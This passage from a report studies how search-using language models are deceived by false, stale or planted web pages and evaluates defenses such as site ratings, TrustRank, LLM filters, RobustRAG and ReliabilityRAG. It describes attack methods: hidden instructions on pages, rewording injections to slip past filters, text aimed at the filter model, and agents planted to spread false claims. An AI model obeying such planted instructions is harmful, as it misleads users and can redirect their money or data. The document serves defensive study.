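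The site's name also influences models. In the SMeL Test, all the models trusted Reddit more than the other unreliable sources. o3 included unsupported claims from Reddit in 61–87% of its summaries, and those from the anonymous forum 4chan in 41–54%. This ranking is reasonable on average because Reddit contains a lot of useful information, but it also makes a false post there more likely to end up in an answer.

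The content of a claim has less effect on whether models accept it than one might hope. Yu and colleagues sorted their claims into four levels of plausibility and tested them on groups of agents using Qwen models. After ten rounds, the agents accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and 82.4% of the impossible ones, which included a claim about the largest prime number (there is none). Agents were somewhat less likely to accept false claims in subjects with strict rules. They accepted 72.4% of those about mathematics and 98.1% of those about commerce, where new products appear all the time and a false one does not stand out.

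### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those in the Synthetic Web and SMeL tests, and the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Dong and colleagues tested in SafeSearch between September and November 2025, so the exact rates from these tests are out of date. However, *DRNoise* still found such failures in the next generation, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which Yu and colleagues tested in groups of six agents. One agent in each group had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five had no such instructions. The table shows the percentage of those five that accepted the claim after ten rounds. In the first column, all six agents ran on the same model. In the second, Qwen3-8B promoted a sample of 100 of the claims, and the other five agents ran on the named model.

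| Model | Same model promotes the claim | Qwen3-8B promotes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.9 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.1 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1 | 73.2 |

The three newest models were much more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none was immune. All four did better against articles written by Qwen3-8B, perhaps because a weaker model writes less convincing ones. The comparison is not exact, because the columns also differ in their claims and in how the agents were connected. If weaker models do write less convincing articles, better models will help the people who write false pages as well as the systems that read them.

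Web pages were probably the main influence on these agents, although they also received messages and kept notes. In tests with Qwen3-8B, agents accepted 85.0% of claims when they had only web search and 27.5% when they had only messages from other agents.

The false beliefs also affected later advice. When Yu and colleagues asked agents for three recommendations in a category that included the invented item, GPT-5.5 listed it in 35.5% of answers and Claude Opus 5 in 15.3%. None of the studies covers models released in the last months of 2026.

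Finished products may also behave differently from the researchers' own search systems. In NPR's test of six chatbots in the summer of 2026, only 7% of answers failed to challenge a false story. That is far below most of the rates in this section, but NPR did not control which pages the chatbots read, and some may never have retrieved a false one. In the laboratory tests, researchers made a false page available to the model every time.

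## Judging a page by its source and content

Developers can try to remove unreliable pages from the search results before the model reads them. The simplest checks judge one page or site at a time by its publisher, its text or the sites that link to it. These checks take less work than comparing what different pages say, but all of them miss some unreliable pages and reject some reliable ones.

### Lists of sites and human ratings

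A developer can block known bad sites or permit only known good ones. Either way, a program checks a page's web address against a list, which takes almost no time. A blocklist admits any site that nobody has reported yet, so a scammer can get past it by moving a fake shop to a new address. A list of permitted sites stops the scammer but also excludes every accurate site that its compilers have not heard of.

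For news, developers can base their lists on ratings by human experts. NewsGuard's raters consider an outlet's accuracy, its editorial independence and whether it corrects its mistakes. Media Bias/Fact Check, a similar service, sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility. These ratings are especially useful for breaking news because they are available before anyone has checked the story.

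Careful ratings are slow and expensive to produce. Evaluating a single outlet can take months, and the outlet may have changed by then. Ten thousand ratings would cover only 0.03% of the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August release, although the best-known outlets account for a much larger share of what people read.

A rating also describes a site's average page, but the model reads only one specific page. Reddit has both expert repair advice and planted advertisements, so a single rating will be wrong about some of its pages. A newspaper with an excellent record may still have an article from March that gives June 30 as the effective date of Colorado's AI law.

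### Ratings by language models

Language models can rate news outlets much faster than people can. In an early test, *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* (2023) compared ChatGPT's ratings with those of human experts and found a correlation of 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three later models. The researchers started with 7,715 English-language news sites, half of which NewsGuard considered reliable, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text. Each model read a site's home page and labeled the site reliable or unreliable, without a definition of either word. The models correctly labeled 85–97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini labeled a third of those unreliable.

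Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 977 of the sites. The models agreed with more than 90% of its high and low ratings but differed on outlets of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini classified 75% of these as unreliable and Llama 3.1 classified 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable. A developer who used one of the stricter models as a filter would exclude many usable outlets.

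The losses would also depend on an outlet's politics. In tests by Loru and colleagues, all three models mislabeled reliable right-leaning outlets substantially more often than reliable outlets in the center or on the left. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 outlets with the views of experts and of people from different political camps. For US outlets, all the models were closest to people on the center-left, while the pattern for German outlets was more varied. This closeness doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, since the center-left may be right about some outlets. But Loru and colleagues measured errors against NewsGuard's ratings, and a filter with those errors would remove reliable right-leaning reporting more often than reliable reporting from the center or left.

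The models' explanations suggest that tone influences their ratings. When Loru and colleagues asked for keywords, the models often described reliable sites with terms such as "neutral tone" and unreliable ones with "sensationalism". These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its rating, but if tone matters, a propagandist can improve a site's rating by writing calmly. Two of the models also associated local news with reliability, an association that a fake local newspaper can easily exploit.

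Models may also rate famous outlets well only because their training data reflects those outlets' reputations, which would not help with unfamiliar sites. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) audited eight models and found that larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones made more errors. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam) found a similar pattern in nine models' ratings of the country's 20 most popular outlets. Declining is better than guessing, but it leaves the developer without a rating for the outlets that human raters are also least likely to have covered.

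Breaking the task into parts can make the ratings less dependent on general impressions. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, turned the criteria of professional fact-checkers into prompts and combined the model's responses into a rating. A developer can then see which responses lowered an outlet's rating, though the model may still know too little about an obscure outlet to respond accurately.

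### Teaching a model to restrict its searches

A developer can also apply a list before the search by limiting the query. Most search engines accept operators, short codes that limit results to one site, exclude a word or set a date range. But models rarely use operators, even when their instructions recommend them.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to use operators more often. Their system, WebFilter, learns by trial and error. The model searches Google and answers a question, and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. For most answers the reward is

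$$R = 0.4\,z + 0.2\,c + 0.4\,F.$$

Here $z$ is 1 if a larger model judges the answer correct and 0 if not, $c$ is 1 if the larger model judges that operators improved the search, and $F$ measures how much the answer's words overlap with the reference answer's, from 0 to 1. A perfect answer earns 0.8 without helpful operators and 1 with them. If this formula gives zero, the model still earns 0.1 for using any operator, which encourages it to experiment early in training. The model loses a full point for an answer in the wrong format.

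With the reward for using search operators, the share of queries containing them rose from under 10% to over 75%. That includes queries with operators such as "AND" and the minus sign, so the share limited by site or date may be much lower.

The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini judged correct. DeepResearcher is a competing system that uses the same underlying model and can also browse websites.

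| Test | WebFilter, no operator rewards | Reward for using operators | Both rewards | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 82.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 59.9 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| 2Wiki | 58.2 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.2 | 27.6 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 65.8 | 65.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

The two rewards together raised the score on every test except Natural Questions, with the largest gain, 9.3 points, on 2Wiki. WebFilter's largest lead over DeepResearcher was only 1.5 points, on Bamboogle, which is about two of that test's 125 questions. The paper gives WebFilter's MuSiQue score as 30.0 in one place and 29.0 in another, and which system ranks first on that test depends on which score is correct.

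These tests measure how well the model answers factual questions, and nobody planted false pages in the results. The higher scores therefore show that the model searches better, but not how well it resists deception. Its instructions also named Wikipedia and Chinese government sites as examples of trusted sources, so the method has some of the weaknesses of a list of trusted sources. In one case, a search limited to Wikipedia found nothing useful, and the model found the answer only after removing the limit. Date limits are also imperfect. El Lahib and colleagues found that a third of the pages Google returned under such a limit contained information from after the cutoff date.

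### Trust that spreads through links

Links between sites can extend human judgments to sites that nobody has rated. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) builds on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. A person vets a small number of seed sites, and trust spreads from the good ones through their links. Trust weakens with each step, because the chance of reaching a bad site grows with distance. A site also divides the trust it passes on among all the sites it links to, since people tend to choose links less carefully when they add hundreds of them.

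The scores satisfy the equation

$$t = \alpha M t + (1-\alpha)\,d.$$

- $t$ is the list of trust scores, with one score for each site.
- $M$ is a table of links. If site $j$ links to site $i$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 divided by the number of sites that $j$ links to. Otherwise it is 0.
- $d$ is the starting trust. It adds up to 1, divided equally among the good seeds, and every other site gets 0.
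- $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a score comes from links. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 0.85.

Because $t$ appears on both sides, a program starts with $t = d$ and applies the equation repeatedly until the scores settle.

Suppose the Colorado legislature's site is the only seed and links only to a newspaper. The newspaper links back to the legislature and also to a law firm, which links to nobody. The three scores are then

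$$t_{\text{leg}} = 0.85\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,t_{\text{news}} + 0.15,\qquad t_{\text{news}} = 0.85\,t_{\text{leg}},\qquad t_{\text{firm}} = 0.85\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,t_{\text{news}}.$$

The solution is 0.235 for the legislature, 0.200 for the newspaper and 0.085 for the law firm. Dividing by the highest score gives 1, 0.85 and 0.36. The law firm's score would be the same if it were a content farm whose owner had posted the link in the newspaper's comments. A fourth site with a perfect explanation of the law would score zero if none of these three linked to it.

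Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled by August 2003. They first looked for sites whose links led to many others, since these would spread trust furthest. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory. The team therefore kept only candidates listed in a major directory, checked 1,250 of them by hand and chose 178 as good seeds. Each had an identifiable owner, such as a government body, a university or a company.

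To measure the results, one of the researchers classified a sample of 1,000 sites, of which 748 were usable and 135 were spam. The team divided all the sites into 20 groups, once by TrustRank and once by PageRank, which uses no human judgments. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, while almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second PageRank group were spam. TrustRank was less effective lower down, and spam made up 31% of its eleventh group.

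More than 13 million of the sites (43%) had no links from other sites and got a trust score of zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this acceptable, because a search engine ranks such sites low anyway. The zero scores are a bigger problem for a language model that searches for obscure facts, since the only page with the answer may be on one of these sites.

Spammers can also earn links from good sites. Some build a "honey pot" of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to their spam. A good site that links to the manuals then passes trust to the spam. *Topical TrustRank*, a later refinement, acknowledges that no single method detects every kind of spam.

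Even a perfect spam detector would not find false or outdated pages on honest sites. Pages also collect links over time, so older pages have an advantage if a search engine applies TrustRank to individual pages. When Colorado's governor signed the replacement act in May 2026, pages about the original law had already had two years to collect links.

### The accuracy of a site's facts

Popular sites can have many links pointing to them and still be unreliable, so Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried to score sites by accuracy in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a fact it gives is correct. To find these facts, they used programs that turn a page's text into three-part statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

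Nobody can check billions of statements by hand, so the method estimates the facts and the sites' accuracy together. It can begin by assuming that every site is 80% accurate. It then estimates which statements are true, giving more weight to sites with higher accuracy, and uses the results to update each site's accuracy. In the simplest version, the new accuracy of site $w$ is

$$A_w = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i=1}^{n_w} p_i,$$

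where $n_w$ is the number of statements from the site and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that statement $i$ is true. Four statements with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give an accuracy of 0.7. The two steps then repeat.

The extraction programs make far more mistakes than the websites do. The team illustrated this with eight pages, of which four give Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Counting these results would make the two answers look equally likely and would count some of the programs' errors against accurate pages. The full method therefore also estimates how reliable each program is and whether a page contains the statement.

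The team applied the method to 2.8 billion statements from more than 2 billion pages. It then checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their statements were trivial, like those on a Hindi film site that mostly gave the films' language as Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found good sites that a ranking based on links would have missed. It also identified popular sites with unreliable facts. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

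The method only works for sites that state enough simple facts. Only 5.6 million of the 26 million sites had the minimum of five correctly extracted statements. Neither an explanation of which companies must comply with Colorado's law nor a biased product ranking can be broken into three-part statements. The Google team acknowledged that copying is another weakness. If a fake shop copied a real brand's product descriptions, they would be just as accurate as the originals.

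A site can even score lower for correctly reporting a recent change. The scores depend partly on what most sites say, and the team got better results when it used Freebase, a database of facts, to set the starting accuracies. Just after the governor signed the new Colorado act, the method could therefore have marked the legislature's correct date as an error.

### Quality scores for pages

Language models can score any page with text, including pages that state few simple facts. SourceBench, the study by Jin and colleagues, instructs its scoring model to give full marks for accuracy to pages that support their claims with primary sources, such as governments, universities or scientific work, and full marks for neutrality to pages with a clinical or academic tone, several viewpoints and no emotional language. Pages with fewer than 300 characters of text lose marks for relevance unless they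 are perfectly concise answers.

These signs are useful on average, but the writer of a false page can supply most of them. Zhu and colleagues found that false documents were most persuasive when they looked like academic papers, and a scoring model that rewards an academic tone may favor them. Like an educational classifier, the model may also give low scores to useful forum posts.

In SourceBench, a page's freshness score was almost unrelated to its other scores, so an outdated page is about as likely as a current one to score well for accuracy, neutrality and reputation. A developer who screens pages by their average score could easily keep an outdated one.

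It is also unclear how much these scores help a model answer correctly. On SourceBench's 20 questions from HotpotQA, systems that cited more accurate pages tended to answer better, but systems that cited pages with better-identified authors tended to answer worse. The comparison covered only nine systems, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) studied this question with far more data in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Llama 3 8B answered 3,610 factual questions using passages from Wikipedia, and they tried to predict how good each answer would be. They first used estimates of how relevant the passages were and how predictable their text was to the model. These predictions had correlations of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31 with answer quality for three search methods. Adding scores for the passages' readability and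 general quality changed the correlations to 0.29, 0.33 and 0.31.

The gain is small, but the test left little room for quality scores to help because all the passages came from Wikipedia, which has no content farms or fake shops. The result suggests that developers gain little from scoring a well-curated collection for quality, but it doesn't show how much such scores help on the open web.

### A reminder and a filter

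SafeSearch tested defenses on sets of search results that each contained one planted bad page. Dong and colleagues first added a reminder to the model's instructions to be careful with unreliable websites, which did little. They then had GPT-4.1 mini remove any results it considered unreliable before passing the rest to the model that wrote the answer. This filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages (its recall) and halved the attack success rate for both search agents tested. The two figures are consistent, since removing the only planted page usually prevents the harm.

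GPT-4.1 mini could recognize some unreliable pages when that was its only task, but it often relied on such pages when answering a question, even when reminded to be careful. The SMeL Test found a similar gap between judging sources and using them. Checking pages in a separate step therefore has an advantage over asking the answering model to be careful, although it means reading every page twice.

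The recall figure comes from artificial pages that the researchers did not design to be stealthy. When they read the filter's reasoning, they found that it caught most of the pages because they were fairly easy to spot. Pages written to avoid detection would probably get through more often.

A filter also removes good pages. To estimate how many, suppose that 4.3% of 10,000 search results are bad, the share of probable content farms that Dong and colleagues found in Google's results, and that the filter has the same recall of 44.2% and wrongly removes 5% of good pages. The 5% is an assumption, and real content farms may be easier or harder to recognize than the pages in SafeSearch.

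| | Bad pages | Good pages | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 430 | 9,570 | 4.3% |
| Removed | 190 | 479 | 28% |
| Kept | 240 | 9,091 | 2.6% |

More than 70% of the removed pages are good, because good pages far outnumbered bad ones before screening. If bad pages occur independently, the chance that at least one of ten results is bad and reaches the model falls from 36% to 22%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the bad share of the removed pages to 67%, but 2.5% of the kept pages would still be bad, and only higher recall would reduce that figure much.

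The filter's performance also depends on the subject. In the earlier example of subjects that attract content farms, 21.5% of the search results are bad. In that case, 71% of the pages the filter removes are bad, but 14% of the pages that remain are bad too. The filter makes fewer wrong removals here, but the model reads many more bad pages.

Losing the only page with the right answer is much worse than losing one of fifty similar news stories, which does no harm. Such a page may also be more likely than average to be lost if it is hard to read, as the Colorado amendment is.

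Moving doubtful pages to the bottom of the list would avoid these losses, but it probably wouldn't protect the model much. In SafeSearch and in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the position of a bad page made little difference when the model received the text of all the results. The same filter can also run before pages are indexed, which gives the developer more time to check doubtful removals.

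### Filters against hidden instructions

Checks on a page's source or facts may miss hidden instructions, so developers need other defenses. One is to extract only the text that visitors can see, which keeps the model from receiving instructions hidden in the rest. But this doesn't remove an instruction posted openly in a forum comment.

A second kind of filter looks for text addressed to an AI system. Matching pages against a list of suspicious phrases is fast, but an attacker can avoid detection by rewording the instruction. A language model can recognize more variations, but it must separate attacks from the many ordinary instructions on the web, such as recipes and software manuals, and from articles about prompt injection that may quote a real attack. The filtering model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can include instructions meant for the filter.

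Attackers can try many wordings, and they need only one that works. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attempts, independently of one another. The chance that it misses at least one of 20 versions is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

An attacker who can test the filter in advance can then publish the version that got through.

The structure of a search system can give more protection than its designers intended. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in SafeSearch, for two kinds of attack, with fixed search and with the deep research system.

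| Model | Hidden instructions, fixed search | Hidden instructions, deep research | Misinformation, fixed search | Misinformation, deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1 | 14.6 | 93.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 16.3 | 92.7 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 | 8.9 | 75.0 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 3.3 | 43.9 | 35.6 |

The deep research system had no special filter for instructions, yet it stopped most of the attacks that had worked on the first three models. This is probably because it processes the pages in several steps before it writes the answer, and those steps are more likely to drop an instruction than a factual claim. GPT-5 mini resisted nearly all hidden instructions in either system, so training can also provide much of the protection. The test used the same planted pages for every model, but an attacker who knew how a system worked could write instructions designed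 to survive its intermediate steps.

Since some instructions will get past any filter, developers can also limit the harm those instructions can do. They can deny the model that reads web pages access to the user's email and bank account, which it doesn't need, and require the user's approval before the system sends a message or makes a payment. For a narrow question, they can also restrict the model's output. If it can return only a date for the Colorado law, an instruction to recommend a fraudulent legal service has no effect, but the page can still make it return the wrong date.

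## Checking retrieved pages against one another

A false page with a calm tone on a reputable site can pass every check of its source and style, but it may still contradict the other search results. If nine pages out of ten agree, a system can discard the tenth. An attacker then has to get the same false claim onto several of the retrieved pages, which is much harder than getting it onto one. But pages can also agree because they are all out of date or copied one another.

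### Separate answers from each page

When a model reads ten pages together, one false page can change how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented an early defense called RobustRAG. The model answers the question ten times, each time from a single page, so one false page can corrupt only one answer. The system then combines the ten answers.

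For multiple-choice questions, the system takes the most common answer. If one answer leads the next by more than $k'$ votes among the genuine pages, $k'$ false pages cannot change the result. Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. Another version adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token after reading each page.

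Xiang and colleagues tested their defence, RobustRAG, by planting one page among ten Google results. The planted answer appeared in at most 15% of RobustRAG's answers, compared with more than 90% of an undefended system's answers in the worst cases. For 26–38% of short-answer questions, they also proved that no inserted page, whatever its text, could make RobustRAG's answer wrong.

The defense made some answers worse when there was no attack. A few keywords are a poor basis for a biography, and the quality score of Mistral 7B's biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, adding up probabilities lowered the same model's accuracy from 69% to 62%. Having the model read pages in groups of three removed the loss in accuracy, but a false page then spoiled one answer in four instead of one in ten.

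Reading pages one at a time also fails when the answer depends on several pages. In the supplier task from *DRNoise*, for example, the false review might be the only page that gives an answer on its own. Xiang and colleagues suggested splitting such questions into simpler ones.

### A graph of contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also had the model answer from each page separately, but they used these answers only to decide which pages to keep. The method has five steps:

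1. The model answers the question from each page alone. The system drops any page for which the model replies "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.5, the pair counts as contradictory.
3. The system builds a graph with one point for each page and a line between every two pages whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of pages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.
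5. The model reads the pages in this set together and writes the final answer.

The paper illustrates this with five pages, two of them corrupted. Two sets of mutually consistent pages tie for the largest: pages 1, 2 and 3, and pages 1, 2 and 5. Pages 3 and 5 must contradict each other, since otherwise all four pages would form a larger set. The system keeps the first set because page 3 ranks above page 5 in the search results. If pages 4 and 5 are the corrupted ones, the comparison failed to detect the conflict between page 5 and the first two pages, and only the search ranking excluded page 5.

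With $n$ pages there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten pages require ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and one final answer. With Mistral 7B, this took 0.61 seconds for a typical question, compared with 0.17 seconds for an undefended system. Most of the extra time went into the ten separate answers, and the 45 comparisons took 0.03 seconds.

Finding the largest set is an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Ten pages have only 1,024 possible sets, and 20 pages have about a million, which a program can check in milliseconds. Fifty pages have more than $10^{15}$ possible sets.

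### What the guarantee assumes

Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of a corrupted page in the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are corrupted and that the comparison's errors are independent and limited in frequency. These errors are reporting a contradiction between two honest pages and missing one between an honest and a corrupted page. If the comparison makes no errors, the method removes all corrupted pages as long as they make up less than half of the list.

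The false-alarm rate must be below $\mu/m$, where $m$ is the number of honest pages and $\mu$ is a constant smaller than one-half, so the limit gets stricter as the number of honest pages grows. A comparison that wrongly reports a contradiction for 5% of honest pairs can meet this condition only with fewer than ten honest pages. In simulations, however, the method did better than the theorem guarantees. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 20% or 40% of real contradictions missed, corrupted pages almost never entered the chosen set until there were about three of them among ten pages, or seven among 20.

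The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because a wording that hides one contradiction may hide the others too. Shen and colleagues tested this with planted answers of the form "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The comparison rarely marks such an answer as contradicting A. In a version of the method for longer lists, a planted page in first place entered the final set for 72% of questions with this wording, compared with 61% with the usual wording. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose the correct half of the answer.

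The limit of one-fifth applies only to pages relevant to the question. In the RealtimeQA test data, only 26% of the retrieved texts on average contained the exact correct answer, partly because they were short extracts that Google had cut off. A list of ten would therefore contain two or three useful pages, so a single planted page would exceed the limit.

### Longer lists and measured results

For lists of 50 pages, the system draws two pages at random, has the model answer from that pair, repeats this 20 times, and builds the graph from the 20 answers. Each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the page ranked above it. A page in 50th place has about a 2% chance of appearing at least once in the 40 draws, which protects the model from false pages at the bottom of the list. But a page in 25th place has only a 28% chance. If the Colorado legislature's page ranked there, the model would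 probably never read it.

The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten pages. In the attacks, one page contained an instruction, repeated several times, to give a false answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which another model scored out of 100.

| Test | Position of planted page | No defense | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | No attack | 77.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
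| RealtimeQA | First | 49.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| RealtimeQA | Last | 64.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Natural Questions | No attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Natural Questions | First | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Natural Questions | Last | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Biographies | No attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies | First | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies | Last | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost at most one point without an attack and kept most of its accuracy under attack. Its clearest advantage over RobustRAG was on biographies, where the final model could read whole pages instead of keywords. Differences of a few points on RealtimeQA mean little because the test had only 100 questions. Results were similar when the planted page contained false facts instead of an instruction.

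The sampling version depends more on where a planted page ranks. For Mistral 7B, a planted page at the top of a 50-page list lowered accuracy on RealtimeQA from 72% to 54%, while one at the bottom had no effect.

ReliabilityRAG also outperformed RobustRAG when several pages were planted. With four planted pages among the ten, Mistral 7B answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly using ReliabilityRAG, compared with about 26% using RobustRAG. For this test, however, Shen and colleagues had replaced every page that lacked the correct answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it. Ordinary search results would rarely include such a large majority of pages with the correct answer.

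### When the majority is out of date

Suppose a search on May 21 returns five pages about Colorado's AI law. Four articles from the spring give June 30 as the effective date, and one page about the new act gives January 1, 2027. The four articles agree with one another and contradict the fifth page, so they form the largest consistent set. The system removes the fifth page, which is correct, and the model answers June 30. Ranking the new page first would not help, because rank only breaks ties. Without this defense, the model would have received both dates.

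The problem can last well beyond the first few days. Suppose 30% of the relevant pages give the new date and a search returns ten of them at random. The chance that at least one has the new date is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. The chance that six or more do is 5%, and there is a 10% chance of a tie. In about 82% of searches, then, the results include the correct date and the method removes it. Pages that their owners have already corrected can also count toward the old date, since the search engine may still have the old copy.

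Outdated pages seem to cause more conflicts in search results than false ones do. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine Google's results for 458 queries, most of them from collections known to produce conflicting answers. Outdated information caused the conflict for 62 queries and misinformation for only five. For another 115, the pages expressed different opinions or reported different research findings. The shares would differ for ordinary queries, but pages that disagree with the majority are often written in good faith.

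### Giving newer pages more weight

Shen and colleagues suggested that the system could give each page a weight and choose the consistent set with the highest total instead of the one with the most pages. A developer could use this to favor recent pages. Suppose a page's weight halves every $h$ days. One page that is $b$ days old then outweighs $n$ pages that are $a$ days old if

$$2^{-b/h} > n\,2^{-a/h}, \quad\text{or}\quad a-b > h\log_2 n.$$

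A page must be more than two half-lives newer than four articles to outweigh them. If the page about the new Colorado act is 60 days newer than the four articles, the half-life must be under 30 days. But with that half-life, one false page dated today would also outweigh four accurate articles from two months ago. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on dates or search rank because attackers can manipulate both.

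*Stale-Document Poisoning* tested a ranking method that takes dates into account, using sets of one current and two outdated documents on medicine or law. The method reduced the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It helped little when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could make it favor the outdated documents. Attackers can exploit this by misdating pages. Fang and colleagues showed that models also rank passages higher when they carry false recent dates.

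A page with an accurate, recent date can still be the wrong one. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that nearly all the misleading pages in two earlier tests, including *HoH*, were older than the correct ones, so a model could do well by always choosing the newest page. They built a harder test that includes newer pages that answer slightly different questions. For example, a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards comes with a 2026 page about the record among artists, which names Taylor Swift, although someone else holds the overall record. Other pages come from unreliable sites that republish an old claim with a new date.

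### Primary documents and effective dates

The date a rule stops applying is more useful than the date someone wrote about it. For each of 50 rules that had changed, *Stale-Document Poisoning* showed models the same old document twice, once with a current date on which the old rule still applied and once with a later current date. Changing only the current date had little effect on the answers. Also telling the models when the old rule had stopped applying made Qwen2.5 72B switch to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

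Primary documents, such as the text of a law, are preferable because a statute usually gives its own effective date, and a replacement act often identifies the law it replaces. A news story may include neither. But the Colorado legislature's site also has the original act, SB 24-205, which looks as official as its replacement, SB 26-189. A system that prefers official pages still has to find out that the original was replaced. In the experiment, the researchers supplied this information.

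A system could also identify the kind of conflict before deciding how to handle it. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that prefers the newest source when pages differ because of their dates and presents all sides when they differ in opinion. When pages contradict each other on a fact, it scores each page on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. Scoring pages this way added only 2.1% to accuracy, and according to the paper, the consistency criterion may favor an incorrect majority.

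Models often misidentify the kind of conflict. The best model that Cattan and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified it correctly for 65.3% of the queries. Telling models the correct kind raised the share of appropriate responses by an average of 24 percentage points. But most of this improvement was in how models presented differences of opinion. For conflicts involving outdated or false pages, Gemini improved only from 74% to 80%.

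### Copies that look like separate sources

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or other licensed republishing.

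Copies never contradict one another, so each one enlarges the set of pages that agree. Four reprints of a mistaken agency story would outvote reports from three newspapers that had each checked the facts. A limit on the share of corrupted pages does not solve this problem, because one error at the agency can produce any number of corrupted pages.

Models that read all the copies can make the same mistake. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted.

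| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note, but it also rejected every true claim that carried one. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim, because it accepted 64% of claims that had just one unlabeled report.

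### Tracing copies to their origin

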